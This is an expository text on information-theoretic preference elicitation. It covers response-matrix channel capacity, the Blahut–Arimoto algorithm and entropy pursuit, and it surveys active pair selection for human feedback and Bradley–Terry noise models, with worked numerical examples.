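In words, all underlying answers with positive probability must stand out equally, and no answer with zero probability may stand out more than they do. Otherwise, moving a little probability from an answer that stands out less to one that stands out more would increase φ. The condition is also sufficient because φ is concave in u, so a point where no small shift increases φ must be a maximum.

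At an even split, the divergences in the running example are 0.326 bits for "first" and 0.265 bits for "second". Because they differ, the even split is not optimal, and "first", which has the less noisy row, should have more weight. Shannon found the same tendency in a three-symbol channel where noise never affects the first symbol but can turn the second and third into each other. If each of those two turns into the other one time in ten, the best weights are about 0.41 for the first symbol and 0.295 for each of the others.

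### Shannon's closed form

If every underlying answer has positive weight, Gallager's condition is a set of m equations, and Shannon solved them for an invertible matrix. Write v for the distribution of recorded answers, u^T P. For each row z the condition becomes

−Σ_y P_zy log₂ v_y = h(P)_z + C

Multiplying by the inverse matrix P⁻¹ isolates log₂ v. Because the rows of P⁻¹ also sum to one, the constant C passes through unchanged:

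v_y = 2^(−C − a_y), where a = P⁻¹ h(P)

The entries of v must sum to one, so C = log₂ Σ_y 2^(−a_y). The last step is to recover u from u^T = v^T P⁻¹. For the running example:

P⁻¹ has rows (1.167, −0.167) and (−0.5, 1.5)

a = (1.167 × 0.469 − 0.167 × 0.881, −0.5 × 0.469 + 1.5 × 0.881) = (0.400, 1.087)

2^(−0.400) + 2^(−1.087) = 0.7577 + 0.4706 = 1.2283

C = log₂ 1.2283 = 0.297 bits

v = (0.7577/1.2283, 0.4706/1.2283) = (0.617, 0.383)

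u = (0.528, 0.472)

With this u, both divergences are 0.297 bits, as Gallager's condition requires. To four decimal places, the information per question is 0.2967 bits, compared with 0.2958 for an even split, a difference of less than one bit over 1,000 questions. A questioner who ignored the lean when choosing u would therefore lose almost nothing, but ignoring it when interpreting the answers would be a much worse mistake.

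The lean itself does little harm. At an even split she errs 20% of the time, and someone who errs 20% of the time in both rows has a capacity of 0.278 bits, slightly less than hers. If we take her to answer properly six times in ten and otherwise click from habit, the habit is partly predictable, so it adds less noise than a coin flip would. If the habitual clicks all went to the first text, her rows would be (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.6), and an even split would give 0.396 bits.

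### Options that should have no weight

With two options whose rows differ, the best u always gives both some weight. With three or more, the best weight for an option can be zero. Consider this matrix:

| Underlying answer | Recorded: first | Recorded: second | Recorded: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

The third row is the average of the other two. A person who prefers the third text records it one time in ten, no more often than someone who prefers either of the others, and splits the rest of her answers evenly between the first and the second.

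With u = (0.5, 0.5, 0), the recorded answers have the distribution (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The divergence from this distribution is 0.447 bits for each of the first two rows and zero for the third, which is identical to it. Gallager's condition holds, so the capacity is 0.447 bits and the third option's best weight is zero. If the questioner instead gives the third option weight w and divides the rest equally between the other two, the distribution of recorded answers stays the same, but the average row entropy rises and φ falls to (1 − w) × 0.447. A question on which each of the three texts is equally likely to be her favourite therefore yields 0.298 bits, a third less than one where the first two are equally likely and the third has no chance.

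Pallone and colleagues prove this in general. If all the rows differ and one is a weighted average of others, the best u gives that row zero weight. Because entropy is concave, the row is noisier than the rows it averages are on average. Moving its weight to those rows, in the same proportions, therefore reduces the noise without changing how often each answer is recorded. They call a channel inadmissible if the best u gives any option zero weight, because the questioner would learn faster by offering fewer options.

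The questioner could include a third text that the person answering almost certainly won't prefer, or remove the third text. Removing it may change how she answers. If the 10% of answers that went to "third" are divided between the other two in proportion to their existing shares, the rows become (0.889, 0.111) and (0.111, 0.889), and the capacity rises to 0.497 bits. If those answers are instead split evenly, the rows become (0.85, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.85), and the capacity falls to 0.390 bits.

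A zero weight also reflects only how many bits the answers carry. A company deciding which of three products to launch may still need to know how many people prefer the third, even if asking them is inefficient. It would then do better to find out why those people hardly ever choose the third product.

### Singular matrices

The matrix above is singular (it has no inverse), so different values of u can produce the same recorded answers.

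| u | Distribution of recorded answers | φ, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) | 0.447 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) | 0.224 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) | 0 |

A researcher who knows the matrix perfectly and has millions of recorded answers can't tell whether half the people prefer the first text and half the second, or everyone prefers the third. The table is also a counterexample to the MIT slides' claim that every u producing the best distribution of recorded answers reaches capacity. The matrix of the person who never admits to a tie is singular too, and one of her answers reveals the most, 0.531 bits, when true ties have probability zero and each side is equally likely to win.

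Singular matrices can also have more than one best u. In another of Shannon's examples, there are four symbols, each of which can arrive in two equally likely ways. Imagine four buttons in a ring, and a person who presses either the right one or the next one round:

(0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5)

If all four underlying answers are equally likely, the recorded answer has 2 bits of entropy and each row has 1 bit, so φ is 1 bit. If only the first and third are possible, φ is still 1 bit. The questioner can then identify the underlying answer with certainty, because the two never lead to the same button. Shannon notes that these two alone are enough to reach capacity.

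All four rows differ in this example, but there is more than one best u, so distinct rows don't guarantee a unique one when the matrix is singular. Pallone and colleagues take distinct rows to be enough for φ to be strictly concave, and so for the best u to be unique. The example also shows why Gallager's condition needs "≤" for options with no weight, where their paper prints "<". When only the first and third answers are possible, the second and fourth have zero weight, but their divergence is exactly 1 bit, equal to the capacity. The best distribution of recorded answers is still unique, as the MIT slides prove, and here it is a quarter for each button.

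### When the closed form fails

Shannon's closed form needs a square, invertible matrix, and even then it can give an impossible result. Nakagawa, Takei and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of the Convergence Speed of the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm*, keep the first two rows of the matrix above and try several third rows. The table adds the singular case and gives each third row's divergence from (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), the distribution of recorded answers when only the first two options have weight. By Gallager's condition, the third option should get some weight only if this divergence is more than 0.447 bits.

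| Third row | Divergence, in bits | Best weight for the third option |
|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.35, 0.35, 0.3) | 0.222 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.449 | almost 0 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.737 | 0.138 |

The matrix in the second line is invertible, and its third row is not an average of the others. People who prefer the third text record it three times as often as anyone else, but their answers are still so noisy that the best weight for that row is zero. For this matrix, the closed form gives weights of about (0.629, 0.629, −0.258) and overstates the capacity at 0.479 bits. The negative weight cannot be a probability. It arises because the formula only requires the weights to sum to one.

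The u that achieves capacity may give an option some weight but less than an equal share. In the last line, where half the people who prefer the third text record it, the capacity is 0.466 bits, a little more than the 0.447 available from the first two options alone. Splitting u evenly among the three options gives only 0.436.

One remedy for negative weights, proposed by Saburo Muroga, is to drop an option and solve the equations again, repeating until no weight is negative. Nakagawa, Watabe and Sabu (2016), in *On the Search Algorithm for the Output Distribution*, point out that the number of combinations to try can grow exponentially with the number of options. This hardly matters with three options, but with ten there are 1,013 ways to keep at least two.

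The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm avoids the search. It is the usual choice when the closed form gives a negative weight, when the matrix is singular, or when it isn't square, as with a questionnaire that has no "tie" button. It starts from a u in which every option has some weight, and repeats one update:

new u_z = u_z × 2^D(P_z ‖ u^T P), rescaled so that the weights sum to one

Options that stand out more than average gain weight, and the others lose it. In the running example, the weight of "first" rises from 0.5 to 0.511, then to 0.517, and settles at 0.528. Weights never become negative, and the weights of useless options shrink towards zero.

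The algorithm can be slow. After N steps starting from equal weights, its estimate of the capacity is too low by at most (log₂ m − h(u*))/N bits, where u* is the best u. If u* is (0.5, 0.5, 0), this bound guarantees an error below 0.001 bits only after 585 steps. Nakagawa and colleagues show that the error usually shrinks much faster than this bound, but that convergence can be slow if an option with zero weight has a divergence equal to the capacity.

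For any u, the capacity lies between φ(u; P) and the largest of the divergences D(P_z ‖ u^T P), which gives a simple check on how close u is to optimal. In the running example, an even split shows that the capacity is between 0.296 and 0.326 bits, before any algorithm is run. Nakagawa, Watabe and Sabu base a search method on a geometric interpretation of the upper limit. If each row of the matrix is treated as a point and divergence is used in place of distance, the capacity is the radius of the smallest circle that encloses all the points, and the circle's centre is the best distribution of recorded answers. An option whose row lies strictly inside the circle gets no weight.

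## Which question should be asked next?

A question reaches the capacity of a response matrix only if its predicted answer distribution u is the best one for that matrix. But u depends on what the questioner believes about the person, and each answer changes that belief, so a question that was ideal at the start can be nearly worthless ten answers later. The questioner therefore has to update the belief after every answer and look for a question that suits the updated belief.

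### How an answer changes the belief

In the model that Pallone and colleagues use, an option's score is the weighted sum of its features, and the underlying answer Z is the option with the highest score. A question with m options therefore divides the space of possible weights into m regions, one for each value of Z, and u lists the probability of each region. With two options, the boundary between the regions is flat and passes through the point where all the weights are zero. With three or more options, the regions are wedges that meet at that point.

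Bayes' rule then reweights the regions, using the column of the response matrix for the recorded answer. In the running example, the column for "first" is (0.9, 0.3), so that answer multiplies the odds on the first text by three. The column for "second" is (0.1, 0.7), so that answer multiplies the odds on the second text by seven. Starting from even odds, one answer of "first" gives the first text a probability of 0.75, and one answer of "second" gives the second text a probability of 0.875. If she gives each answer once, the odds on the first text become 3 to 7, so she is still more likely to prefer the second.

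Each further question divides the space along another line, and each resulting cell is weighted by the product of its factors, one from each answer. A cell's weight can reach zero only if the matrix contains a zero, so otherwise later answers can undo the effect of a mistaken answer.

In the running example, the traveller's answers follow the matrix, and the four possible values she places on an hour, £5, £8, £12 and £15, are equally likely at first. She is offered a £30 two-hour train and a £20 three-hour train, in that order. If she answers "faster", the probabilities become 0.125, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.375. The next question could keep the £20 train and change the fare of the faster one.

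| Fare of the faster train | Prefers it if an hour is worth more than | Probability that she prefers it | φ with the faster train listed first, in bits | φ with the slower train listed first, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £26 | £6 | 0.875 | 0.148 | 0.125 |
| £30 | £10 | 0.75 | 0.239 | 0.215 |
| £33 | £13 | 0.375 | 0.272 | 0.286 |

The best next question is the £33 fare with the slower train listed first. The order matters because the best u for this matrix puts slightly more than half the probability on the first option. If she had answered "slower" instead, the best next question would have been the £26 fare with the faster train listed first, at 0.295 bits.

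### Entropy pursuit

Pallone and colleagues use the name entropy pursuit for the rule of always asking the question with the largest φ. Like any other rule, it gains at most K times the channel's capacity from K questions. With the symmetric two-option channel whose capacity is 0.390 bits, removing 10 bits of uncertainty takes at least 26 questions on average, since 25 would yield at most 9.75 bits.

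When the weights can take any value in a range, no number of answers will determine them exactly. Differential entropy, the continuous version of Shannon entropy, measures the remaining uncertainty. It has no natural zero, but differences in it are still meaningful. A drop of 10 bits roughly means shrinking the range of plausible weights to a thousandth of its volume.

Entropy pursuit is a greedy rule because it looks only one question ahead. Pallone and colleagues conclude that it is optimal for any number of questions, even though greedy rules often do badly over several steps. They argue that φ depends only on u and P, not on the history of answers. If some question reaches the best u at every step, each question yields the full capacity, and planning further ahead cannot yield more.

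The conclusion depends on that condition. Suppose the traveller never makes mistakes, and the four values of an hour have probabilities 0.45, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.2. The best u is then an even split, but no fare produces one. The £26 fare splits the probability 45 to 55 and yields 0.993 bits, while the £30 fare splits it 60 to 40 and yields 0.971. Entropy pursuit therefore starts with £26. If she then chooses the faster train, three values remain, and one more question cannot separate all three. Starting with £30 leaves two values whichever train she chooses, so a second question always identifies hers. Over two questions, entropy pursuit gains 1.513 bits on average, while starting with £30 gains 1.858.

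Other conditions can give a weaker guarantee. *Whom to Query for What* (2026), which covers choosing both questions and respondents for group surveys, proves that a greedy rule is near-optimal under several assumptions, including that extra observations never reduce the information and that they bring diminishing returns. The assumption of diminishing returns can fail after a particular answer. In the train example, asking about the £33 fare provides 0.722 bits at the outset, but 0.946 bits once the traveller has chosen the faster train at £26.

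### When no question reaches the best u

Pallone and colleagues work out how often a suitable question exists when the questioner can construct options freely, so that the difference between two options can point in any direction in the space of features. The answer depends on the half-space depth δ of the current belief, a measure John Tukey introduced in 1975. Here, δ is the smallest probability that any cut through the zero point leaves on one side. It cannot exceed one half, because the probabilities on the two sides of a cut sum to one.

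A two-option question with the best u exists exactly when the larger entry of that u is at most 1 − δ. For three or more options, Pallone and colleagues prove that such a question exists if every entry is positive and the largest is below 1 − δ, and that none exists if the largest is above 1 − δ.

Travel is an easy case. If the questioner is sure that the traveller dislikes both expense and delay, the traveller would certainly prefer a train that is cheaper and faster than the alternative. One side of that cut has probability zero, so δ is zero and every split is possible. Films are harder if the questioner has no idea whether a viewer likes or dislikes violence, romance or subtitles. With a bell-shaped belief centred on zero, every cut divides the probability evenly, so δ is one half. The ideal probability of the first option for the running matrix, 0.528, then cannot be achieved.

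For pairs, this restriction makes little difference. With the running matrix, an even split is almost as good as the best u. The loss stays small even for someone who always picks the first film when she prefers it, but picks the second only 1% of the time when she prefers it. Her best u puts about 0.37 on the second film, and an even split achieves 94% of her (tiny) capacity. The restriction doesn't affect symmetric channels, because their best u gives each option 1/m, which is never more than one half.

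Most questioners cannot construct options freely and must choose among existing trains, films or chatbot replies. They will usually miss the best u by some distance, but Pallone and colleagues prove that the loss grows only with the square of the miss. If P is invertible and has no zero entries, and the best distribution u* gives every option some weight, then

(log₂ e / 2κ₂) ‖(u − u*)^T P‖² ≤ C − φ(u; P) ≤ (log₂ e / 2κ₁) ‖(u − u*)^T P‖²

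Here κ₁ is the smallest entry of the matrix, κ₂ is the largest, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a vector. (The last line of the printed proof swaps κ₁ and κ₂, but the statement is correct.) For the symmetric two-option channel with a capacity of 0.390 bits, the losses are:

| u | φ, in bits | Loss, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.390 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.376 | 0.014 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.333 | 0.057 |
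| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.259 | 0.131 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.150 | 0.240 |

Doubling a question's distance from the best split, from 0.1 to 0.2, quadruples the loss. A questioner with many questions to choose from can therefore stop searching after finding one within about 0.1 of the best split.

Pallone and colleagues' Theorem 16 gives an upper bound on the total loss over K questions, but it is printed with the constant r(f) where it needs R(f). The paper uses r(f) in its lower bound on the loss from a question and R(f) in its upper bound. With the running matrix and a belief centred on zero, the first question has to be an even split and loses 0.00086 bits. The paper's recipe gives r(f) = 0.377, so the printed formula would allow a loss of at most 0.00060 bits. Replacing r(f) with R(f) corrects the theorem, which still shows that a questioner who can construct options gains information at a steady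 rate, even when the best u can't be attained.

### From bits to correct predictions

Bits are an indirect measure of success. A shop that wants to predict which of two coats a customer would choose gains nothing from learning her weights more precisely if the prediction stays the same. Pallone and colleagues therefore also study misclassification error. After K answers, the questioner receives a randomly chosen test question with n options and predicts W, the person's underlying answer to it. The error is the probability that this prediction is wrong.

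The two measures are connected by Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how accurately anyone can guess something that is still uncertain. Write S for the test question and I for the information about θ that the answers have supplied. Then

error ≥ (H(W|S) − I − 1) / log₂ n

Suppose the test question has eight options, each equally likely to be the preferred one, so H(W|S) is 3 bits. If each earlier answer supplied 0.390 bits, the error is at least 41% after two answers and at least 2% after five. After six, the lower bound is negative and so places no limit on the error.

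The proof of Theorem 18 has a misprint, a "≤" that should be "≥", in the step that bounds the uncertainty left about W. The answers give no more information about W than about θ, so this uncertainty is at least H(W|S) − I. The printed "≤" would not support a lower bound on the error. With "≥", the proof works and the theorem is correct as stated.

For test questions with two options, the bound is useless even before any answers, because H(W|S) is at most 1 bit and the bound subtracts 1. The full form of Fano's inequality for two options requires the entropy of the error rate to be at least H(W|S) − I, and the simpler version replaces that entropy with its maximum of 1 bit. Without that replacement, when the two options are equally likely, the error is at least 15% after one answer worth 0.390 bits and at least 3.5% after two such answers. After three, the inequality sets no limit.

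Either version shows that too little information guarantees errors, but not that plenty of information guarantees accuracy. If saving an hour by train always costs £10, learning whether a traveller values an hour at £12 or £15 removes uncertainty without improving any prediction of her choices.

### Entropy pursuit against the knowledge-gradient rule

A questioner who cares about predictions could use the knowledge-gradient rule, which chooses the question expected to leave the smallest misclassification error if the test comes right after it. This rule is also greedy, and it needs far more computation because it has to evaluate each possible question against each possible test question.

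Pallone and colleagues compared the two rules in a simulation. The options were 13,108 arXiv papers on condensed-matter physics from 2014, each with a short list of topic scores as its features. They fitted the prior belief to a sample of the papers, reasoning that authors want to read the kind of paper they write. They simulated the users' answers with a symmetric channel and averaged the results over 100 runs.

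Searching all the papers at every step would have taken too long, so each rule chose from a random subsample of 15, which gives 105 pairs. Entropy pursuit computes φ once for each pair, while the knowledge-gradient rule compares each of the 105 questions with 105 test questions, which takes 11,025 calculations. With about as many calculations, entropy pursuit could have searched all the pairs from 149 papers.

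Each rule did slightly better on its own measure across several levels of noise and prior knowledge. Pallone and colleagues recommend entropy pursuit because it needs much less computation. The case for it might be even stronger with equal computing time, though they did not test this. The simulation is weaker evidence about real readers, whose errors may not follow a symmetric channel. It also used only two-option test questions, the case in which their Fano bound gives no information.

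### How many options to offer

If the probability that a person answers properly doesn't depend on the number of options, adding options always increases the capacity of a symmetric channel. In the simulation, entropy also fell faster with triples than with pairs, but prediction errors often did not. Pairs reduced errors faster when the noise was high or the prior was already informative, and triples did so only when the noise was low and the prior was vague.

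Pallone and colleagues call both rules "aggressive" when used with triples, and report that under high noise the rules learned nothing about the user's preferences. They also mention decision paralysis, in which people faced with too many options stop giving useful answers. This may well happen with real people, but it cannot explain the simulation's results, because adding a third option there did not change the share of proper answers.

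Wrong answers did become more frequent with triples, because a random pick is wrong two times in three, compared with one time in two for pairs. When 40% of answers are proper, the error rate rises from 30% to 40%. However, the capacity already accounts for these errors, and at this noise level it is still higher for triples (0.214 bits against 0.119). Perhaps the extra bits concerned distinctions that seldom mattered in two-option tests, but the paper does not settle this.

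A designer can at least calculate how much carelessness a third option can add before it stops being worthwhile. Someone who answers properly 70% of the time with pairs, and guesses at random otherwise, must answer properly at least 54% of the time with triples to reveal as much per question. Their accuracy can therefore fall from 85% to no lower than 69%. Pallone and colleagues advise against using entropy pursuit to choose the number of options, because with a fixed noise level it would always choose more. The designer should estimate a separate response matrix for each number of options. If that isn't possible, pairs are the safer choice.

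### Choosing comparisons for human feedback

Recent work on collecting preference data rarely uses a fixed response matrix. Most of it assumes some version of the Bradley–Terry model, in which errors become more likely as the two scores get closer. The information in an answer then depends on more than u, so choosing a question requires a more general formula. *Beyond Labels* samples possible preferences from the current belief and predicts the answer from each one. It scores a question by the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The subtraction steers the method away from neutral words such as "table", whose labels are uncertain mainly because of noise.

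An even split is no longer enough to make a question good. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), on personalising the vibrations of a device, uses a model similar to Bradley–Terry that adds normally distributed noise to the difference between the scores. If the odds are even and the questioner's uncertainty about the score difference has the same standard deviation as the noise, the answer is worth 0.279 bits. If the odds are even but the questioner is nearly sure that the options tie, with a standard deviation a tenth of the noise's, the answer is worth 0.005 bits. The person's confidence is unknown until she answers, so the method chooses questions using one fixed guess at the noise level.

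Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, turned the same idea into a simple rule. They represent a person's taste as a point in a space of items, with the items she likes best nearest to it. Among pairs where she is equally likely to choose either item, the rule selects the one that divides the space across the direction in which her position is most uncertain. In simulations it performed about as well as maximising the information directly. They also prove that, for any rule in a space of d dimensions, the smallest possible mean squared error shrinks by a factor of 2^(−2/d) per question. In ten dimensions, the error can therefore fall by at most three quarters every ten questions.

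Later methods search for the next question in different ways. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) picks the comparison whose label has the most mutual information with the reward model's parameters. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) selects replies using upper and lower confidence limits on the probability that one beats another. Both assume that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model.

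Another group of methods uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of comparisons can determine the parameters. In a Bradley–Terry model with linear scores, each comparison adds p(1 − p)xx^T to the Fisher information matrix, where p is the probability that the first reply wins and x is the difference between the replies' features. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when both replies are equally likely to win and 0.09 when one has a 90% chance. A valuable pair is therefore close in score but different in features. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses D-optimality, which means choosing the set of comparisons that maximizes the determinant of this matrix.

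Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that such criteria waste labels. D-optimality reduces the overall uncertainty about the parameters, and a related criterion, G-optimality, reduces the largest uncertainty about any one pair. But if the aim is to know which reply wins, a wide confidence interval is fine as long as it lies entirely on one side of zero. Zhao and Jun therefore prefer to label pairs whose interval includes zero, which tend to be near ties. In their experiments on real and synthetic preference data, this approach needed fewer labels than existing methods.

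Whether near ties are worth labelling depends on the purpose. If the better reply wins 52% of the time, it takes about 2,500 labels of that pair alone before its lead over 50% is twice the standard error. Labels on related pairs help, but a developer may not care which of two almost equally good replies is better. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive an information matrix that links the choice of pairs to the purpose of the labels, which is the quality of the model after DPO training. Annotation teams usually receive their work in batches, so the method generates many replies to each prompt and fixes the choice of pairs before any labels arrive. It assumes Bradley–Terry labels. In tests on film reviews and a dialogue dataset, it used labels more efficiently than common rules of thumb.

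Several papers let the noise differ between questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), on teaching robots what people want, sets the sensitivity of the Bradley–Terry model for each question according to the features that the person is likely to attend to. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) compares ways of setting the noise when items are points in a space. A constant setting favours pairs that are far apart because it makes their predicted answers the most reliable, but people may find very different items hard to compare. Other settings remove the effect of distance or model answers as less reliable as distance grows. The assumed noise determines which questions look informative, and a wrong assumption can lead the questioner to choose pairs that people compare unreliably.

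Few of these studies put adaptive questions to real people. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) did, asking each participant about 40 questions on average. The questions compared overall results of a transplant policy, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after surgery. Many of the results were hypothetical, so the researchers could construct options freely, as Pallone and colleagues' theorems require. The study's bounded-error noise model allows a wrong answer only if the two results differ in value by at most a margin δ (unrelated to half-space depth). This suits a participant who struggles with close calls, but it doesn't allow for one who presses the wrong button on an easy question, a mistake that a response matrix handles readily.

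Methods that narrow down the weights geometrically can be adapted to tolerate such slips. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) describes an earlier method that allows a limited number of past answers to be wrong, and another that approximates the belief with a normal distribution and includes response error. Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo, in *Probabilistic Performance Metric Elicitation*, allow more general noise. They ask an expert to compare classifiers and repeatedly reweight a belief about what the expert values, much as in a binary search.

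The questioner may also be able to choose who answers. Liu and colleagues describe methods that score each combination of comparison and annotator, using a Bradley–Terry model that gives each annotator a separate reliability parameter.

Selecting comparisons actively may gain little when labels are cheap. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on models of up to 7 billion parameters, trained with DPO on labels collected during training. Active selection gave almost no improvement in win rate over random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When this model was trained to be harmless using random pairs, its score on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points under one judge, with very large differences between runs, whereas active selection kept the score steady.

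The result applies to one selection rule, which does not maximise information. The rule picks the prompts where the model's replies are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in estimated reward, whereas Zhao and Jun would look for small gaps. The labels also came from other models. Oh and colleagues assume the Bradley–Terry form through the DPO loss, and their experiments do not measure how many human answers choosing better questions would save.

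## When does noise depend on how close the options are?

Pallone and colleagues analyse entropy pursuit using the same response matrix for every question. If the matrix has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), a person errs one time in ten, whether she is comparing a helpful reply with gibberish or two replies she can barely tell apart. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she would almost never err on the first pair and often err on the second.

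### The Bradley–Terry model

Give each option a score, and write Δ for the first option's score minus the second's. The probability that she chooses the first option is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/τ))

The positive constant τ is the temperature. At Δ = 0 she is equally likely to choose either option, and p approaches 1 as the first option's lead grows.

The formula follows from a random utility model, in which a person's impression of each option varies from moment to moment. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a version in which a random disturbance is added to each option's score and the person picks the option with the higher total. If the disturbances are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale τ, the choice probabilities are given by the Bradley–Terry formula.

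The proof is short. A Gumbel disturbance falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x/τ)). Let x be the first option's disturbance, and write t = e^(−x/τ) and r = e^(−Δ/τ). The first option wins if the second option's disturbance is below x + Δ, which has probability e^(−rt). Since t has the density e^(−t), averaging over it gives

∫₀^∞ e^(−t) e^(−rt) dt = 1/(1 + r) = p

The error curve depends on how the disturbances are distributed. In *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025) also consider exponentially distributed disturbances, which make mistakes on easy choices more likely than Bradley–Terry does. If every disturbance has a variance of 1, both models give an error rate of about 7% at a score gap of 2. At a gap of 5, the exponential model gives 0.34% and Bradley–Terry 0.16%. Mikkola and colleagues want to recover an expert's beliefs from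 comparisons, and they note that exact recovery requires knowing both the type and level of the noise.

The temperature τ sets that level. If someone labels a pair correctly 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 and Δ/τ is ln 9, or 2.20. Doubling the temperature halves Δ/τ to 1.10, which is ln 3, so the odds fall to 3 to 1 and the accuracy to 75%. The same change lowers accuracy from 99% to 91% on an easier pair and from 60% to 55% on a harder one.

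Choices alone determine only the ratio of the gap to the temperature, because doubling both leaves p unchanged. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant affects the choice probabilities just as a change of temperature would, without changing which behaviour the function ranks highest.

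### What a fixed matrix discards

If the underlying answer Z is the option with the higher score, the Bradley–Terry model breaks the second of Pallone and colleagues' conditions, because Y also depends on how strong the preference is. An answer can then give more information about the preferences θ than about Z:

I(θ;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(θ;Y|Z)

The last term is zero for a fixed matrix. Under Bradley–Terry, it is the information the answer adds about the size of the preference once the direction is known.

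Suppose each answer is equally likely to come from either of two people, both of whom prefer the first text. One prefers it strongly and records "first" with probability 0.9, while the other prefers it slightly and records "first" with probability 0.55. A researcher who pools their answers gets the single row (0.725, 0.275).

Entropy of the pooled row: 0.849 bits

Average of the two separate entropies: (0.469 + 0.993)/2 = 0.731 bits

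Difference: 0.849 − 0.731 = 0.118 bits

The difference is the mutual information between the recorded answer and which person gave it. This information is lost with a fixed matrix because both people share a row.

The loss is easier to see when the questioner doesn't know which text the person prefers. Suppose the four possibilities below start out equally likely, and she then records "first".

| Her preference | Belief before | Belief after, separate rows | Belief after, pooled row |
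|---|---|---|---|
| First text, strongly | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.3625 |
| First text, slightly | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.3625 |
| Second text, slightly | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.1375 |
| Second text, strongly | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1375 |

The answer removes 0.269 bits of uncertainty with separate rows and 0.151 with the pooled row, again a difference of 0.118 bits. Both methods put the probability that she prefers the first text at 0.725, so after one answer, pooling loses nothing for a questioner who only cares about the direction. If she answers the same question again, with an independent error, and records "second", the pooled row returns the belief to where it started. The separate rows instead raise the probability of a slight preference from 50% to 73%, because people with slight preferences contradict themselves more often.

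Dong and colleagues find the same kind of loss in reward models. If a reward model represents two replies identically, it has to give them the same score, so it merges comparisons that people answer differently. They measure the loss by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each comparison's true probability and the average for its merged group. When comparisons with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.55 are merged, the group average is 0.725 and the loss is 0.118 bits.

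A more detailed representation reduces this loss but can expose cycles in the annotators' averaged choices. When annotators disagree, reply A can beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, each two-thirds of the time. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle, even if each annotator individually follows the Bradley–Terry model. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

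### Adding slips

Under the Bradley–Terry model, errors become vanishingly rare as the gap grows. Real people also press the wrong button on easy questions. One can allow for this by supposing that she first makes a Bradley–Terry choice, and that the record of this choice then flips with probability ε. She records "first" if she chose it and no flip occurred, or if she chose the second option and a flip did occur:

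q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

The curve p accounts for noise in hard choices, where the options are close and a passing thought can change the answer. The flip rate ε accounts for slips and misclicks, which don't depend on how good the options are. The table gives the probability of recording the lower-scoring option at a temperature of 1.

| Score gap | Fixed matrix, 10% errors | Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry with 5% flips |
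|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 47.5% | 47.8% |
| 1 | 10% | 26.9% | 29.2% |
| 2 | 10% | 11.9% | 15.7% |
| 4 | 10% | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| 8 | 10% | 0.03% | 5.0% |

At large gaps, the pure Bradley–Terry error rate keeps shrinking, by a factor of about 2.7 for each extra point of score. With flips, it levels off at ε. Raising the temperature doesn't reproduce this floor. A temperature of 2.7 would give 5% errors at a gap of 8, but it would also give 41% errors at a gap of 1, compared with 29% under the model with flips. Near a tie, a few flips have much the same effect as a slightly higher temperature, so distinguishing ε from τ requires comparisons with large gaps.

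The levelling-off limits how far a single label can shift the odds. Suppose the questioner is sure that one reply leads by 8 points but not which one. A label multiplies the odds that the chosen reply is the leader by nearly 3,000 under pure Bradley–Terry, but by just under 19 with 5% flips. A misclick on an obvious comparison can therefore badly distort scores fitted with the pure model.

Flips can be more likely in one direction than the other. If a person makes a Bradley–Terry choice and then records it according to the running example's matrix, she records "first" with probability 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p. The fixed matrix still describes her if Z means the choice she made in her head. But that choice is partly random, so the model breaks Pallone and colleagues' first condition (that the preferences and the question determine Z) rather than their second.

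### Noise in the response and noise in the preferences

The noise can also enter earlier, in the weights a person gives to the options' features. For example, a traveller might value an hour at £12 on average. In one question, the faster train costs £10 more and saves an hour, so it is better by £2. In another, the faster train costs £20 more and saves two hours, so it is better by £4.

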